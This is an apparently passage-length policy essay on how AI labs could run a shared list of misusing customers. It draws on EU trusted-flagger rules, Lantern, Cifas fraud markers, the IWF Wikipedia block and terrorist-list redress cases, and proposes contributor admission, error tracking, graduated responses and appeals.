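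The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on trusted flaggers* (2026) appeared on the same day and cover admission, suspension and revocation. On 18 November, Jahangir (2026) reported in *EU Border Agency Frontex Tests the Limits of Europe's Trusted Flagger Rules* that the Commission planned to adopt them before the end of the year. The guidelines will not be binding even after adoption.

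The draft guidelines would improve trusted flaggers' annual reports by providing a template that asks, for each notice, which law the flagger relied on, what the platform did and whether the platform disputed the notice, according to the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Submission on the Draft Commission Guidelines on Trusted Flaggers*. But trusted flagger status has no end date, and the initiative warns that an organisation could keep its privileges long after the reasons for granting them have lapsed. It wants flaggers with government ties to reapply every two years.

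By 6 November 2026, regulators had admitted 90 flaggers in 22 countries. Their notices make up only about 0.1% of those that very large platforms receive, according to the draft cited by Euroconsumers (2026), a consumer organisation. The rest come from ordinary users and others without the status, so the EU does not require accreditation to report something.

### What a removal rate measures

Debunk.org, a Lithuanian organisation that investigates disinformation and scams, sent Meta 1,468 reports as a trusted flagger between April and December 2025. Meta acted on 1,465 of them, or 99.8%, after an average of about 75 hours. Debunk.org's *2025 Yearly Report of Trusted Flagger Work* presents this rate as evidence of "a consistently high level of accuracy".

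Most of Debunk.org's reports were probably accurate. They covered scams such as fake doctors selling miracle cures and swindlers who posed as Interpol and charged fraud victims a fee for a nonexistent refund. But the success rate can't establish that the reports were accurate. Each report covered an average of 18 Facebook pages, and a report would still look successful if Meta removed 17 scams and one honest shop. Debunk.org gives the same number, 26,255, for the pages it reported and the pages Meta removed, although three of its reports failed. It also searched for breaches of Meta's standards, so a removal doesn't show that a page was illegal. It gives no figure for pages that Meta later restored.

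A removal rate depends on the platform as well as the flagger. Suppose a share *a* of a flagger's notices are correct, and the platform removes a share *p* of the correctly reported content and a share *q* of the wrongly reported content. The removal rate is then *ap* + (1 − *a*)*q*. In the table, both platforms remove 99% of correctly reported content, but the careless platform removes 95% of wrongly reported content and the careful one removes 20%.

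| Share of notices that are correct | Removal rate at the careless platform | Removal rate at the careful platform |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98.6% | 91.1% |
| 60% | 97.4% | 67.4% |

At the careless platform, a flagger that is wrong four times in ten looks almost as good as one that is wrong once in ten. Giving flaggers' notices priority may make this worse. The *Joint submission from Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and ARTICLE 19* (2026), by two groups that defend free expression, warns that platforms may assess these notices less thoroughly. If they do, flagger status itself raises the removal rate, and a regulator that relies on that rate will think it chose its flaggers well.

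A platform can also make a good flagger look unreliable by not acting on its reports. According to heise online, the federation of German consumer organisations sent AliExpress three reports in 2025, including one about a children's toy banned in the EU, and AliExpress removed nothing. Three reports are too few to estimate a rate, but the toy case shows that a flagger can be right even when the platform refuses to act.

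*There is literally zero funding* (Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin, 2026) reports similar problems, based on interviews with people from seven of these organisations and a later workshop. One flagger was certain that some content broke specific laws, but platforms replied that it didn't violate their terms of service. Another had sent tens of reports and found perhaps fewer than ten in the EU's public database of platforms' decisions. A third complained that some big pages had been taken down three times and were now coming back again. A removal rate would count three successes whether the platform was wrong to restore harmful pages or the flagger was wrong three times about harmless ones. The researchers did not interview platforms or regulators, so this is only the flaggers' account.

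### The Internet Archive notices of 2019

One of the clearest known failures of an expert flagger happened before the DSA. In April 2019 the Internet Archive, a nonprofit digital library, received notices flagging more than 550 of its web addresses as terrorist propaganda. According to the library's blog, the addresses included Project Gutenberg's collection of out-of-copyright books, a scholarly article, US government broadcasts and the main page for all the books on the site.

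The library found the mistake by looking at the addresses. Its staff worried about what would happen if they had no time to look, because the EU was then considering a law that would give websites one hour to remove terrorist content.

The library at first blamed Europol, the EU's police agency, because the emails came from a Europol address. It later corrected its post. A French police unit that specialises in reporting online content had chosen what to flag and sent it through Europol's system. Europol said it had no part in how national units assess content.

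That unit would presumably have passed a test of expertise, so an admission test is not enough. A limit on volume might have helped, since anyone who checked the first ten addresses would probably have stopped the other 540. The wrong name on the emails was also a problem. The draft EU guidelines suggest two-factor authentication for flaggers, which helps a platform confirm whose account sent a notice, but the library also needed to know who had judged the content. On a shared list, that organisation's record should suffer when an entry is wrong.

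### The dispute over privileged reporting

In *On “Trusted” Flaggers*, Appelman and Leerssen describe competing views of trusted-flagger schemes. Supporters see them as a source of expertise, while critics see them as a way for public and private powers to take over moderation without being accountable for it, or as a show of inclusion that changes little.

The critics mainly fear censorship by favoured organisations. The Global Network Initiative calls priority treatment "a form of privileged access to content moderation systems". A government that orders a platform to remove something has to follow legal safeguards, but an agency with flagger status could get it removed by sending a notice. Opponents in Germany have called the flaggers "opinion police".

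Defenders answer that flaggers don't remove anything. The platform decides what to remove, and the public can read the flagger's annual reports. The Bundesnetzagentur says that flaggers do not censor. EFF, a critic of the system, accepts that it can help platforms find illegal content more efficiently.

A platform's own decision protects users if the platform actually examines the flagged content, as the Internet Archive did. Public reporting protects them if the reports list mistakes, which they don't yet have to do. An AI lab's own decision offers much weaker protection than a platform's, because a lab that receives a customer's billing identifier has no content to examine. Labs therefore have to be stricter than the EU about who may add entries.

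The sharpest current dispute is about Frontex, the EU's border agency. On 27 October 2026 the Commission proposed that Frontex monitor social media for migrant smuggling and other threats at the border, and seek trusted flagger status. Frontex could also ask national authorities to order platforms to remove content or hand over information about users. Gullo (2026) reports in *European Commission Plan to Give Frontex Trusted Flagger Status Is A Threat* that EFF and 27 other groups asked the Commission to withdraw the plan.

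The Commission's draft recommends that authorities with the power to order removals should not be flaggers, because platforms may confuse a notice with an order. Frontex could only request orders, so the plan may comply with the wording. But a platform that receives a notice from an agency that can request an order has good reason to remove the post to avoid one. None of the 90 flaggers admitted by November was an EU agency or a law enforcement body, so there is no experience yet of how platforms would react.

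### Admission tests for contributors

The labs would do better to check whether a contributor gains anything from the listing itself than to copy the EU's independence test. The EU requires a flagger to be independent of the platforms that receive its notices. The labs can't require this because most contributors to their list will be labs that also receive entries.

The labs can copy the emphasis on past work. An applicant could submit 20 closed cases with the evidence, and two reviewers from different organisations could judge each one without seeing the applicant's conclusion. If each reviewer spent an hour on each case, this would take 40 hours in total. The labs should keep the rest of the procedure short. One flagger told Sekwenz and colleagues that accreditation took six to seven months and more than 200 hours of work, and another knew of organisations that never applied because the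 work is unpaid. A small lab without 20 cases could send its findings through an existing contributor, which would check the evidence and take responsibility for the entry.

The labs should also set these conditions:

- The contributor has enough staff to follow the rules on reviewing entries, keeping evidence and answering recipients.
- Each entry names the organisation that judged the evidence, even if another organisation's system delivers it.
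- A new contributor may add at most ten entries a week until reviewers have checked a random sample of them against the evidence.
- Admission lasts two years, and the contributor reports any large change in its investigations team before then.

The limit of ten is a judgment call, and labs may need to relax it during a large attack. The provisional entries described earlier could cover most such emergencies.

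The labs should also admit each contributor only for a named field, such as network intrusion, fraud, biological weapons or model copying. A team that reads attack logs well may know little about virology and could mistake vaccine research for weapons work. Under the DSA, applicants propose their own areas of expertise, and the French child-protection group e-Enfance has eight, from scams to public security. Sekwenz and colleagues found that three of the organisations they studied had chosen more areas than their own websites described. The labs should therefore require applicants to make a separate case for each field. A contributor could still send a tip outside its field to a lab qualified to investigate it.

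In the EU, a regulator that is neither a flagger nor a platform decides who is admitted. The labs have no such body, and the Forum depends on the companies it would have to judge. The labs could appoint a small panel, with a majority from outside the industry, to decide on admissions and suspensions.

### An error record for each contributor

After the panel admits a contributor, it needs to know how often that contributor is wrong. It should count individual entries rather than reports, since one report can cover many customers, and keep a separate record for each field. An entry counts as correct or false only after somebody has examined evidence of what the user did, in either the contributor's logs or the recipient's. If a recipient merely closed the account, the entry stays undecided. Otherwise, as with the removal rate, a contributor would look accurate because others had believed it.

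Suppose a lab adds 200 entries in a year and rates them all at 90% confidence. Reviewers reach a conclusion on 50 and find 38 correct and 12 false, so 76% of the decided entries were right. Recipients should treat this lab's 90% ratings as roughly 76% until its record improves. Most of its entries should not have gone on the list under the threshold suggested earlier.

The 50 decided entries may not represent the other 150. Customers who complain are probably more often innocent than those who stay silent, which makes the contributor look worse than it is. But a wrongly listed customer who never learns of the entry can't complain, which makes the contributor look better. The panel should publish the number of undecided entries beside the error rate and have reviewers decide a random sample of them. It also shouldn't draw conclusions from a handful of cases.

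The response should depend on the kind of failure:

1. After a single false entry, the contributor explains the cause and searches its other entries for the same mistake. In the stolen-key example, Lab A would look again at every customer it had listed because of requests made with an access key.
2. If fewer than 90% of a contributor's decided entries in a field are correct, recipients lower the weight of its entries, and another contributor has to approve new ones.
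3. If a whole batch looks wrong, or the contributor can't produce its evidence, the panel suspends its right to add entries while it investigates. The contributor can reply before the panel makes a final decision.
4. A contributor that knowingly lists an innocent customer loses the right permanently.

A suspended lab should continue to receive entries. Cutting it off would expose its users to attackers the other labs know about, and would make the panel reluctant to suspend a large member. The suspension must reach recipients' software automatically, to avoid the gap BVDW found in the EU system. The suspended lab's existing entries, and copies with the same origin numbers, would carry a warning until someone has reviewed them.

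Three in four of the example lab's entries were right, and suspending the lab would lose those warnings too. The second step therefore lets it keep adding entries if another contributor approves them.

Contributors may also hide mistakes to protect their records. To discourage this, the panel could exclude an entry from the error rate if the contributor voluntarily withdraws it before a recipient has acted on it. The panel should still track these withdrawals, since a lab that posts carelessly and withdraws entries later creates unnecessary work for its competitors.

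### Governments, vendors and rivals

Some contributors want a customer listed for reasons that have little to do with safety. A good error record offers limited protection against this, because an organisation can be accurate in general and still be biased in the few cases it cares about.

Governments often know things the labs can't, but a lab that depends on a government for contracts or permits may find it hard to ignore that government's entries. Public bodies with no power to punish a lab or its users could apply like anyone else, as financial supervisors in several EU countries have done. Police, intelligence services and authorities that can issue orders should send tips instead, marked as coming from a government. A qualified lab could then list the customer if it finds enough evidence in its own logs. Otherwise, the tip remains a lead. Orders should go through the legal channel so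 that nobody mistakes a tip for an order.

The Global Network Initiative points out that a public body's formal powers are too narrow a test, because a police unit that can't order a removal may still be investigating the person who posted the content. Labs should therefore ask a public body whether it has an open case against the customer.

Security vendors sell protection, so they benefit when threats look numerous. The EU has a similar problem with copyright holders and anti-piracy firms, several of which are trusted flaggers. Under the draft guidelines, regulators should examine commercial applicants more closely, according to *Private companies can become ‘trusted flaggers,’ EU digital law draft guidance says* (Brandstätter, 2026). BVDW objects that the Act makes no such distinction and that regulators should look at the quality of the notices. An error record answers much of this objection,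 because a careful vendor can use it to prove itself. But the labs should refuse entries from any vendor that earns money per entry, and a vendor should disclose when it lists a competitor or a competitor's client.

Labs have the strongest interest in some listings, such as those of rivals they accuse of copying their models. A rival could also abuse the system by supplying bad information, as in the disputed allegations against Kaspersky. A contributor that lists a competitor should declare its interest, and a reviewer from an organisation that doesn't sell AI models should read the evidence before the entry goes out.

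The same precaution applies to the error records. A lab could get the panel to suspend a competitor by repeatedly disputing its entries, so a recipient's objection should count against a contributor only after a neutral reviewer has agreed with it.

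## Acting on a match

Even when contributors are careful, each recipient has to decide what to do when one of its customers matches an entry. Closing the account immediately takes almost no effort, because software can do it without anyone reviewing the case. Investigating takes staff and time, and an attacker may carry on in the meantime. GIFCT lets each member decide for itself, but some other schemes require members to investigate first.

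### Lantern's duty to review

Lantern is the closest working model for the AI labs because its members tell each other about accounts as well as files. The Tech Coalition, an alliance of technology companies, launched it in 2023 to fight child sexual exploitation. By the end of 2025, Lantern had 31 members, three of them financial institutions. A member that finds abuse on its service can share an entry, called a "signal", which the others can check against their own users.

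Lantern members shared 983,602 signals in 2025, according to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025* (2025). Most were web addresses (574,702) or hashes (369,230), and 32,729 were keywords and AI prompts. Only 6,941, or 0.7%, were account information, the kind that AI labs most need to exchange. Members reported acting on 31,504 accounts because of Lantern, although the figure is 31,485 on another page of the report.

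Companies acted on more than four times as many accounts as there were account signals, partly because one signal can lead to several accounts. In one case, Meta shared a link with MEGA, a file-hosting company. A MEGA employee opened it and confirmed that it led to abuse material, and MEGA disabled the link and closed four accounts.

Under Lantern's rules, a recipient must review a signal itself and may act only if it finds a breach of its own policies. Companies that want to join must show that they have a team able to investigate by hand. The Tech Coalition does not say how many matches members reviewed and then dismissed, so outsiders can't tell whether the reviews are thorough.

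Members also deleted 44,210 signals in 2025, including 453 pieces of account information. Some may have been wrong, and others may have reached the end of their retention period. The Tech Coalition keeps only the date and type of a deleted signal, so the figure can't be used to calculate an error rate.

The consultancy BSR examined the plans for Lantern before the launch. According to its *Tech Coalition Human Rights Impact Assessment of the Lantern Program*, participants commit to manually reviewing every signal from outside their own platforms. But BSR warned that while most participants did review signals by hand, others "may automatically action signals without verifying the violating content or conduct". It said members might use Lantern so differently because some had few moderators and because companies disagreed about how to govern content. Laws could also pressure a company to act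 on everything it received.

Automatic action is risky because signals are "further decontextualized when shared across platforms", as BSR warned in 2023. That warning isn't evidence that members acted automatically in 2025, when 22 members used Lantern through its user interface and five connected their own software to it. The Tech Coalition wants more members to connect their software, which would speed up matching. Unless those members also hire reviewers, they will find it harder to fulfil their duty to review.

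### The Colombian police cartoon

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon that resembled the national police crest and showed three officers beating a person on the ground. Sixteen months later, Meta's software removed it because a reviewer had mistakenly put the image in a bank (an internal list of hashes) meant for criminal organisations. The user appealed, and Meta upheld the removal under a different policy. It later admitted that both decisions were wrong.

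The software had removed identical copies of the cartoon too. Users appealed 215 of those removals and won 210 times, according to the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022). The Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about content, found that these reversals had not led Meta to take the image out of the bank. Each successful appeal corrected one removal, but the software could go on removing other copies. Meta barred the Board from publishing the total number of removals.

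Meta had two safeguards. Two reviewers had to agree before an image could be added to this type of bank, and the appeals set off an alert to Meta's engineers. The alert went out at about the time the user's post came down, but a month later the image was still in the bank. Meta corrected the error only after the Board took up the case.

The Board recommended that Meta reassess any banked item with high rates of appeal and of successful appeal, and limit how long it takes to remove wrongly banked items. It also asked Meta to publish error rates for each content policy. Meta responded in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* that it expected more teams to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses action on an item after a small number of successful appeals. It refused to publish the error rates, arguing that they would give an incomplete picture because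 other parts of its system may catch a bank's mistakes.

A circuit breaker could catch bad items early while rarely pausing typical ones. Suppose users normally win one appeal in ten, and a company stops acting on an item if its first three appeals succeed. If the appeals are independent, about one typical item in a thousand would trigger the pause. An item with the cartoon's overturn rate would trigger it 93% of the time, after three appeals instead of 215.

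An entry about an AI customer may match only one account at each lab, so the labs can't wait for three appeals. If one lab finds that an entry is false, the others should stop acting on it until the contributor has checked it again. If the lab finds instead that it matched the entry to the wrong account, the other labs need only check their own matches.

### How a Wikipedia listing barred British editors

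Acting on a match can also harm people nobody has accused of anything. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) keeps a list of web addresses with child sexual abuse content, and most British internet providers block the addresses on it. On 5 December 2008, the IWF added two Wikipedia pages, an article about a 1976 album by the German band Scorpions and a page about the album's cover image. The IWF considered the image potentially illegal.

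The providers tried to block only those two pages. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Technical aspects of the censoring of Wikipedia* (2008), a post on a security research blog, explains how they ended up preventing people from editing the rest of the site:

1. Each provider's system picked out all traffic to Wikipedia's servers, because two pages there were on the list, and sent it through a proxy.
2. The proxy compared each requested page with the list and let nearly everything through. But Wikipedia now saw the proxy's address instead of the reader's, so a big provider's customers all seemed to be at a handful of addresses.
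3. Wikipedia relied on those addresses to tell its anonymous editors apart. When a vandal damaged an article, barring the vandal's address also barred everyone else behind the proxy.
4. Those people could not get around the bar by registering, because Wikipedia did not accept new accounts from a barred address.

*2008 IWF action* (2008), a page on Wikipedia's administrators' noticeboard, estimates that the blocking affected 95% of residential internet users in the UK. Most of them probably never tried to edit an article. The IWF had listed the article's address with a lowercase "v" where Wikipedia uses a capital, so people could still read the article if their provider's software was case-sensitive. Some providers displayed an error that looked as if the page did not exist, and many help-desk staff did not know that their employers blocked anything.

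Wikipedia's volunteers identified the listed pages in just over three hours, probably because the same image had caused a dispute in the United States that May. The block lasted until 9 December. According to Light Blue Touchpaper, such a block would normally have gone unnoticed for days or weeks.

The way providers carried out the block, combined with a Wikipedia safeguard the providers had not considered, harmed editors regardless of whether the IWF was right about the image. A lab could cause similar harm by suspending a software firm's account, which may carry requests from thousands of the firm's own customers, who would all lose the service. If one of the firm's access keys is stolen, the lab should disable that key and leave the others working. It should also make sure that its other safeguards don't treat the restriction as a new sign of misuse, because one doubtful match could then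 lead to a series of penalties.

### Cifas and its fraud markers

British banks have a long-running system for warning each other about people. Cifas, a nonprofit with more than 775 member organisations, runs the National Fraud Database, where members file a record, or "marker", on people they connect with fraud. The marker can stay there for six years. Cifas' *National Fraud Database Principles* set a standard of proof with four parts:

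- The member has reasonable grounds to believe that someone committed or attempted a fraud or financial crime.
- The evidence is clear, relevant and rigorous.
- The person's conduct fits one of the database's case types.
- The member has itself refused, withdrawn or ended a product because of the fraud. Exceptions apply if it is obliged to provide the product or the person has already had the full benefit.

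Cifas also requires members that find a marker when checking an applicant to investigate further and confirm that the applicant's personal details are correct before acting on it. Members "must not simply reject an application or close a facility", according to Cifas' *Information for Consumers*.

Members may have more freedom than that leaflet suggests. Cifas (2018) published a post by Nick White, an analyst at the software vendor TruNarrative, who welcomed a rule change that let members decline people automatically. The wording Cifas provides for members' privacy notices also allows for automated decisions. The leaflet is undated, so it's unclear whether it describes a stricter rule, an older one or only the usual practice. Apart from the legal limits on automated decisions, labs should agree in writing, before they start, whether members may act on a match automatically.

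A match can lead a company to reject a genuine application, as a dispute decided in late 2025 shows. A man identified as Mr G applied to Santander for a loan in July 2024. His application was genuine, but his name and several other details matched those in fraudulent applications to other companies. Santander turned him down and filed its own marker for false identity fraud, which caused him difficulty with remortgaging. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5946650* found that the bank seemed to have relied "solely on the information available from third parties" without properly investigating the application. The ombudsman ordered Santander to remove the marker and pay Mr G £200.

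Santander told the ombudsman that the match had obliged it to file the marker. Cifas requires members to file every case that meets its standard of proof, and part of that standard is that the member has refused the customer. A member that refuses someone because of other companies' information could easily think it has met that part. Its marker then looks like a separate finding to the next bank. In another case, *DRN-4937551*, the ombudsman let RBS's marker stand. An investigator had concluded that the bank had enough information to justify it, because the applicant had not disclosed material facts.

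Cifas also runs a separate Intelligence Service, which tells members about possible fraud that doesn't meet the database's standard. Members can treat these reports as leads, but Cifas forbids them to use the reports as any part of their justification for refusing or withdrawing a product.

Singapore's financial regulator takes a similar approach with COSMIC, a platform on which banks exchange information about suspicious customers. Under its 2021 proposal, a bank could put a customer on the watch list only after it had reported the customer to the authorities and decided to end the relationship. Other banks would not have to do the same, according to Global Compliance News' *Singapore MAS proposes information sharing platform to prevent money laundering* (2021). COSMIC is now in operation. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Financial Services and Markets Amendment Act 2023*, banks should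 protect customers by considering other sources as well as COSMIC and letting the customer explain.

### The chance that every lab bars the same person

If one lab bars a customer by mistake, the customer can usually go to another. Suppose five labs each wrongly bar 1% of innocent customers, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that all five bar a given innocent customer is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion, but it rises to 1% if four of the labs copy the first lab's decisions.

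The table applies this to ten million innocent people who want to use all five labs. In the second and third rows, the other four labs investigate the first lab's entries and wrongly confirm some of them, independently of each other.

| What the labs do | Chance that all five bar an innocent person | People affected out of ten million |
|---|---|---|
| Each decides alone | 1 in 10 billion | Almost certainly none |
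| Four investigate the first lab's entries and wrongly confirm 4% | 1 in 39 million | Probably none |
| Four investigate the first lab's entries and wrongly confirm 50% | 1 in 1,600 | About 6,000 |
| Four copy the first lab | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| Every lab copies every other lab | 1 in 20 | 490,000 |

In the last row, an error at any of the five labs spreads to the other four, so the shared list is almost five times as dangerous as a single careless contributor. The third row represents investigators who tend to believe whatever they receive. Even their review prevents about 94% of the harm from copying the first lab.

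*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) proposes measuring this effect by dividing the share of people whom every decision-maker rejects by the share expected if the decisions were independent. When four labs copy the first, the result is 100 million. But each lab still bars only 1% of innocent customers, as it would if it decided alone, so a lab that monitors only its own error rate would not notice the problem.

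Sharing ban decisions can leave more people without an account at any lab than separate decisions would. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) question whether shared decisions exclude more people. They point out that if there are 90 jobs and 100 applicants, ten people will be left without a job whether or not the employers share an algorithm. But they accept that if every firm hires anyone who scores above a fixed threshold, an applicant has a better chance of being hired somewhere when the firms use different algorithms. Account bans work like the threshold, because a lab doesn't have a fixed number of places to fill.

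The labs' mistakes may also be related even if they never copy an entry. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen language model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the rankings were unrelated. Some of them may have been poor candidates whom any employer would reject. In another hiring study, *Monocultural Biases* (2026), training the models further after the initial stage made such exclusion more common. If labs use similar models to read their logs, they may wrongly suspect the same customers, so one in ten billion is a best case.

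Independent decisions also help attackers. If five labs each catch 80% of malicious customers independently, about 67% of those with accounts at all five will keep at least one. This is a serious argument for automatic bans. Leads reduce the problem without requiring labs to copy each other's verdicts, because investigators can use them to decide where to look. A lab can also limit what a suspicious customer can do while it investigates.

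### Five responses and the evidence for each

A recipient should choose the mildest response that deals with the risk. The harsher the response, the more evidence of its own the recipient should have. The time limits in the table are judgment calls.

| Response | What the lab does | What the lab needs | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | An investigator looks at the account's recent activity | A match on identifiers that meet the sharing rules | 14 days |
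| Ask for verification | The lab asks who controls the account or what certain requests were for | A match that still looks right after an investigator has compared the account with the entry | 14 days, with the account open |
| Restrict a capability | The lab turns off one function, such as running commands on other computers | Activity in its own records that fits the entry but may have an innocent explanation | 7 days |
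| Suspend | The lab stops the whole account | Its own records make serious misuse likely, and a narrower restriction would not stop it | 7 days |
| Ban | The lab closes the account | Its own evidence of a breach and of who was responsible, which a second reviewer confirms without seeing the entry | Until an appeal succeeds |

If a time limit runs out and the lab has found nothing more, it should restore the account fully. Otherwise, a temporary suspension can become a ban that nobody decided on. The limit on monitoring matters too, because an investigator may be reading an innocent person's private conversations.

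Verification works best when the lab asks something only the real customer could easily answer. In the stolen-key example, Lab B could call the software firm on a number it already had and ask whether the firm recognised the requests. But a question can warn an attacker, so the lab should keep watching instead if asking would spoil an investigation.

Investigators will object that a lab may see only a harmless-looking part of a crime. This happened to the payments company Block. Meta found people who seemed to be arranging to pay for access to children, and shared signals and background information through Lantern. Block then identified 18 accounts on its Cash App service connected to suspected sales or purchases of abuse material, closed them and reported them to the authorities. According to the Tech Coalition, these payments would have been difficult to recognise without Meta's information.

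The recipient therefore has to show that its customer took part in the crime, as Block could with the payments, but doesn't have to prove the whole crime from its own records. To understand what a payment or an image was for, its reviewer may need to read the contributor's evidence rather than just a short entry. If the contributor can't share that evidence and the recipient's records show only ordinary use, the account should stay open. The labs will miss some criminals this way, but without this rule a customer could lose every account because of evidence that only one lab has seen.

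How long this review takes depends on the identifiers. In the earlier example of a lab with ten million accounts, matching on a single identifier produced about 10,900 matches, most of them false. At half an hour each, reviewing them would take one person 5,450 hours, or almost three years of work. Requiring a second, independent identifier reduced the matches to about 820, which would take about ten weeks. A lab that can't review all its matches should ask for better entries or use fewer of them. Software can rank matches for review, but it shouldn't suspend or ban anyone because of a match.

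### When to restrict first

Sometimes even a few hours are too long. A recipient should be able to restrict an account before it investigates if all of these are true:

- The entry describes a threat to life, to an essential service such as a hospital, or of comparable and irreversible harm.
- The harm could happen, or become unavoidable, before an investigator can look at the account.
- The restriction would stop or seriously delay it.

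An attack on a hospital's network may meet this test. A request for help with a biological weapon may also meet it, even if the weapon would take months to build, because the lab can't take back an answer once the user has it. The dating-app fraud would not meet it. Its victims were losing money every day, but the lab could have waited for an investigator to read the file without putting anyone's life at risk.

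Fairly weak evidence can justify a restriction if the potential harm is great enough. In the earlier calculation, one lab's finding left a 17% chance that the customer was malicious. Restricting that customer is worthwhile if it would prevent more than about five times as much harm if the customer is malicious as it would cause if the customer is innocent. Turning off one function for a few hours usually does an innocent customer much less than a fifth of the harm an attack would do to a hospital.

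But the innocent customer may be the hospital's own security team, using the model to fight the same attack, and losing access could make the attack worse. The lab should therefore tell the customer immediately that it has restricted the function, and provide a way to reach an investigator at any hour. If the customer is a defender, the investigator can restore access within minutes.

An investigator should review every emergency restriction within four hours. If the lab's own records support the entry, the lab can keep the restriction or suspend the account. If they don't, the investigator lifts the restriction and may keep monitoring the account. If nobody has reviewed the restriction after four hours, it should end automatically unless a senior manager extends it and gives a written reason. The manager can extend it only once, for up to four more hours. The lab should count how many emergency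 restrictions its investigators lift. If they lift nearly all of them, the lab is using the emergency procedure too readily.

Some governments have begun to offer companies legal protection for this kind of temporary action against scams. Under the Australian Parliament's *Scams Prevention Framework Act 2025* (2025), a bank that delays a suspicious payment while it investigates can be protected from civil claims. According to National Law Review, the bank must act in good faith, within a limited period and in proportion to the suspected scam. New Zealand's commerce minister proposed similar protection for online services in May 2025. One possible condition, according to *Regulatory impact statements* (2025) from MBIE, the country's business ministry, is that a company must promptly reverse its action if it was wrong.

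## Telling the listed user and hearing an appeal

A lab that reopens an account after a doubtful match corrects its own mistake, but the entry stays on the shared list, and another lab may act on it. The listed customer often knows something the investigators missed, but can't raise it without knowing about the entry and the reasons for it. Governments have the same problem with their lists of suspected terrorists, and courts have forced some governments to change their procedures.

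### The No Fly List

People on the US government's No Fly List may not board any flight that leaves or enters the country or crosses its airspace. The list is part of the larger terrorist watch list. Travellers who have trouble at an airport can apply to the Traveler Redress Inquiry Program, run by the Transportation Security Administration (TSA). For years, the program's replies "neither confirmed nor denied their No Fly status", according to a Justice Department filing quoted in FAS's *No Fly List*.

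Thirteen US citizens sued over the No Fly List in 2010. In *Latif v. Holder* (2014), a federal judge in Oregon ruled that the appeal process was unconstitutional, because people could hardly correct a mistake without knowing what the government believed about them. She ordered officials to tell the plaintiffs whether they were on the list and to give reasons specific enough for them to answer with evidence. She suggested that the government could protect secrets by writing unclassified summaries or showing the full reasons to lawyers with a security clearance. That October, four years after the suit began, the government told seven of the 13 that they were not on the list.

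Citizens and permanent residents can now go through three stages. The first is the ordinary application. In the second, a person on the No Fly List who was refused boarding can ask for confirmation and, where possible, the reasons, and then send in evidence. In the third, the head of TSA either makes a final decision or returns the case to the FBI-run centre that keeps the watch list. The Intercept (2015) reported that a lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union, which represented the 13, called the new procedure "grossly inadequate". The Ninth Circuit accepted the procedure in 2019 for the plaintiffs who were still on the list.

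GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, covers about 20,000 applications that citizens and permanent residents sent to the programme between December 2021 and September 2023. Only 289 were related to the watch list. In 21 of those cases, screeners had confused the applicant with someone else. The other 268 applicants were on the list. Officials removed 88 of them and moved nine to a less restrictive category, so applying helped 36% of the listed applicants.

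Someone can come off the list because the information was inaccurate, because an innocent traveller's details had got into a suspect's record, or because the person has since cut ties with a suspect. GAO does not divide the 88 removals among these causes, so 36% is not necessarily the share of people whom officials had wrongly listed.

Only nine people asked for the reasons behind their No Fly status during the period. Officials downgraded one of them, and the other eight cases were still open at the end. One person went as far as the third stage and stayed on the list. The agencies had no overall deadline for the process. GAO recommended that they set one, but by August 2025 they had carried out only one of its 24 recommendations on the watch list. When someone who has applied for redress also sues, however, the agencies have ten days to send any new information that might change the person's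 status.

*FBI v. Fikre* (2024) shows why removing someone from a list may not settle their case. Yonas Fikre, a US citizen, said that FBI agents had offered to take him off the No Fly List if he became an informant. He sued, and in 2016 the government removed him and asked the courts to dismiss the case. It declared that it would not put him back on the list based on the information it then had. The Supreme Court unanimously let the suit continue because the government had not shown that it wouldn't list him again for doing the same things. A lab that contributed a false entry could also quietly withdraw it to end an appeal. The reviewer should still decide the appeal and forbid the lab to list the customer again on the same evidence.

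The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is the outside body that could check all this, but it has little capacity left. It lost all but one of its members in 2025, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026).

### Kadi and the UN Ombudsperson

The UN Security Council keeps a list of people and organisations that it links to Al-Qaida or the Islamic State (ISIL). Every country must freeze their assets and refuse them entry. In October 2001 the Council's sanctions committee added Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman. The European Union then froze his assets without showing him any evidence or hearing his side.

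The EU's highest court annulled the freeze in 2008 because Kadi had no chance to defend himself, but left it in force for three months so the EU could fix the procedure. The European Commission sent him a summary of the reasons, read his reply and kept the freeze. In 2013 the court ruled for him again. It found most of the reasons specific enough to answer, but Kadi had answered them and the EU had produced no evidence to support them. A fair procedure therefore needs both a summary of reasons and someone to compare the person's answer with the evidence.

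The Security Council created an Ombudsperson for this list in 2009, while the Kadi case was still going on. A petition goes through these steps:

1. The Ombudsperson asks governments for information. This has taken six months in most recent cases.
2. The Ombudsperson questions the petitioner, usually in person, and writes a report with a recommendation. This takes another two to four months, or longer in exceptional cases.
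3. The committee, which consists of the 15 Council members, discusses the report.
4. If the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the name comes off after 60 days unless every member agrees to keep it or one of them takes the matter to the full Council.

By 28 March 2025 the committee had decided 105 cases in this way and granted 72 of them, or 69%, according to the UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *Rapport du Bureau du Médiateur* (2025). It removed another man that June, according to the UN Security Council's *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes One Entry* (2025). The last five decisions before the March count each took 12 to 14 months. In the three refusals, the committee decided on the day the Ombudsperson presented the report, but the two successful petitioners waited about two months after the presentation.

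Like the US figures, 69% is not an error rate. The UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson* (2024) explains that the Ombudsperson asks whether there is enough reason to keep a person on the list now, and does not review the original decision. A petitioner who left Al-Qaida ten years ago can therefore win even if the original listing was correct. Reviewers for the AI labs should decide separately whether the entry was true when the contributor made it and whether it is still justified. Only an entry that was false when made should count against the contributor's error record.

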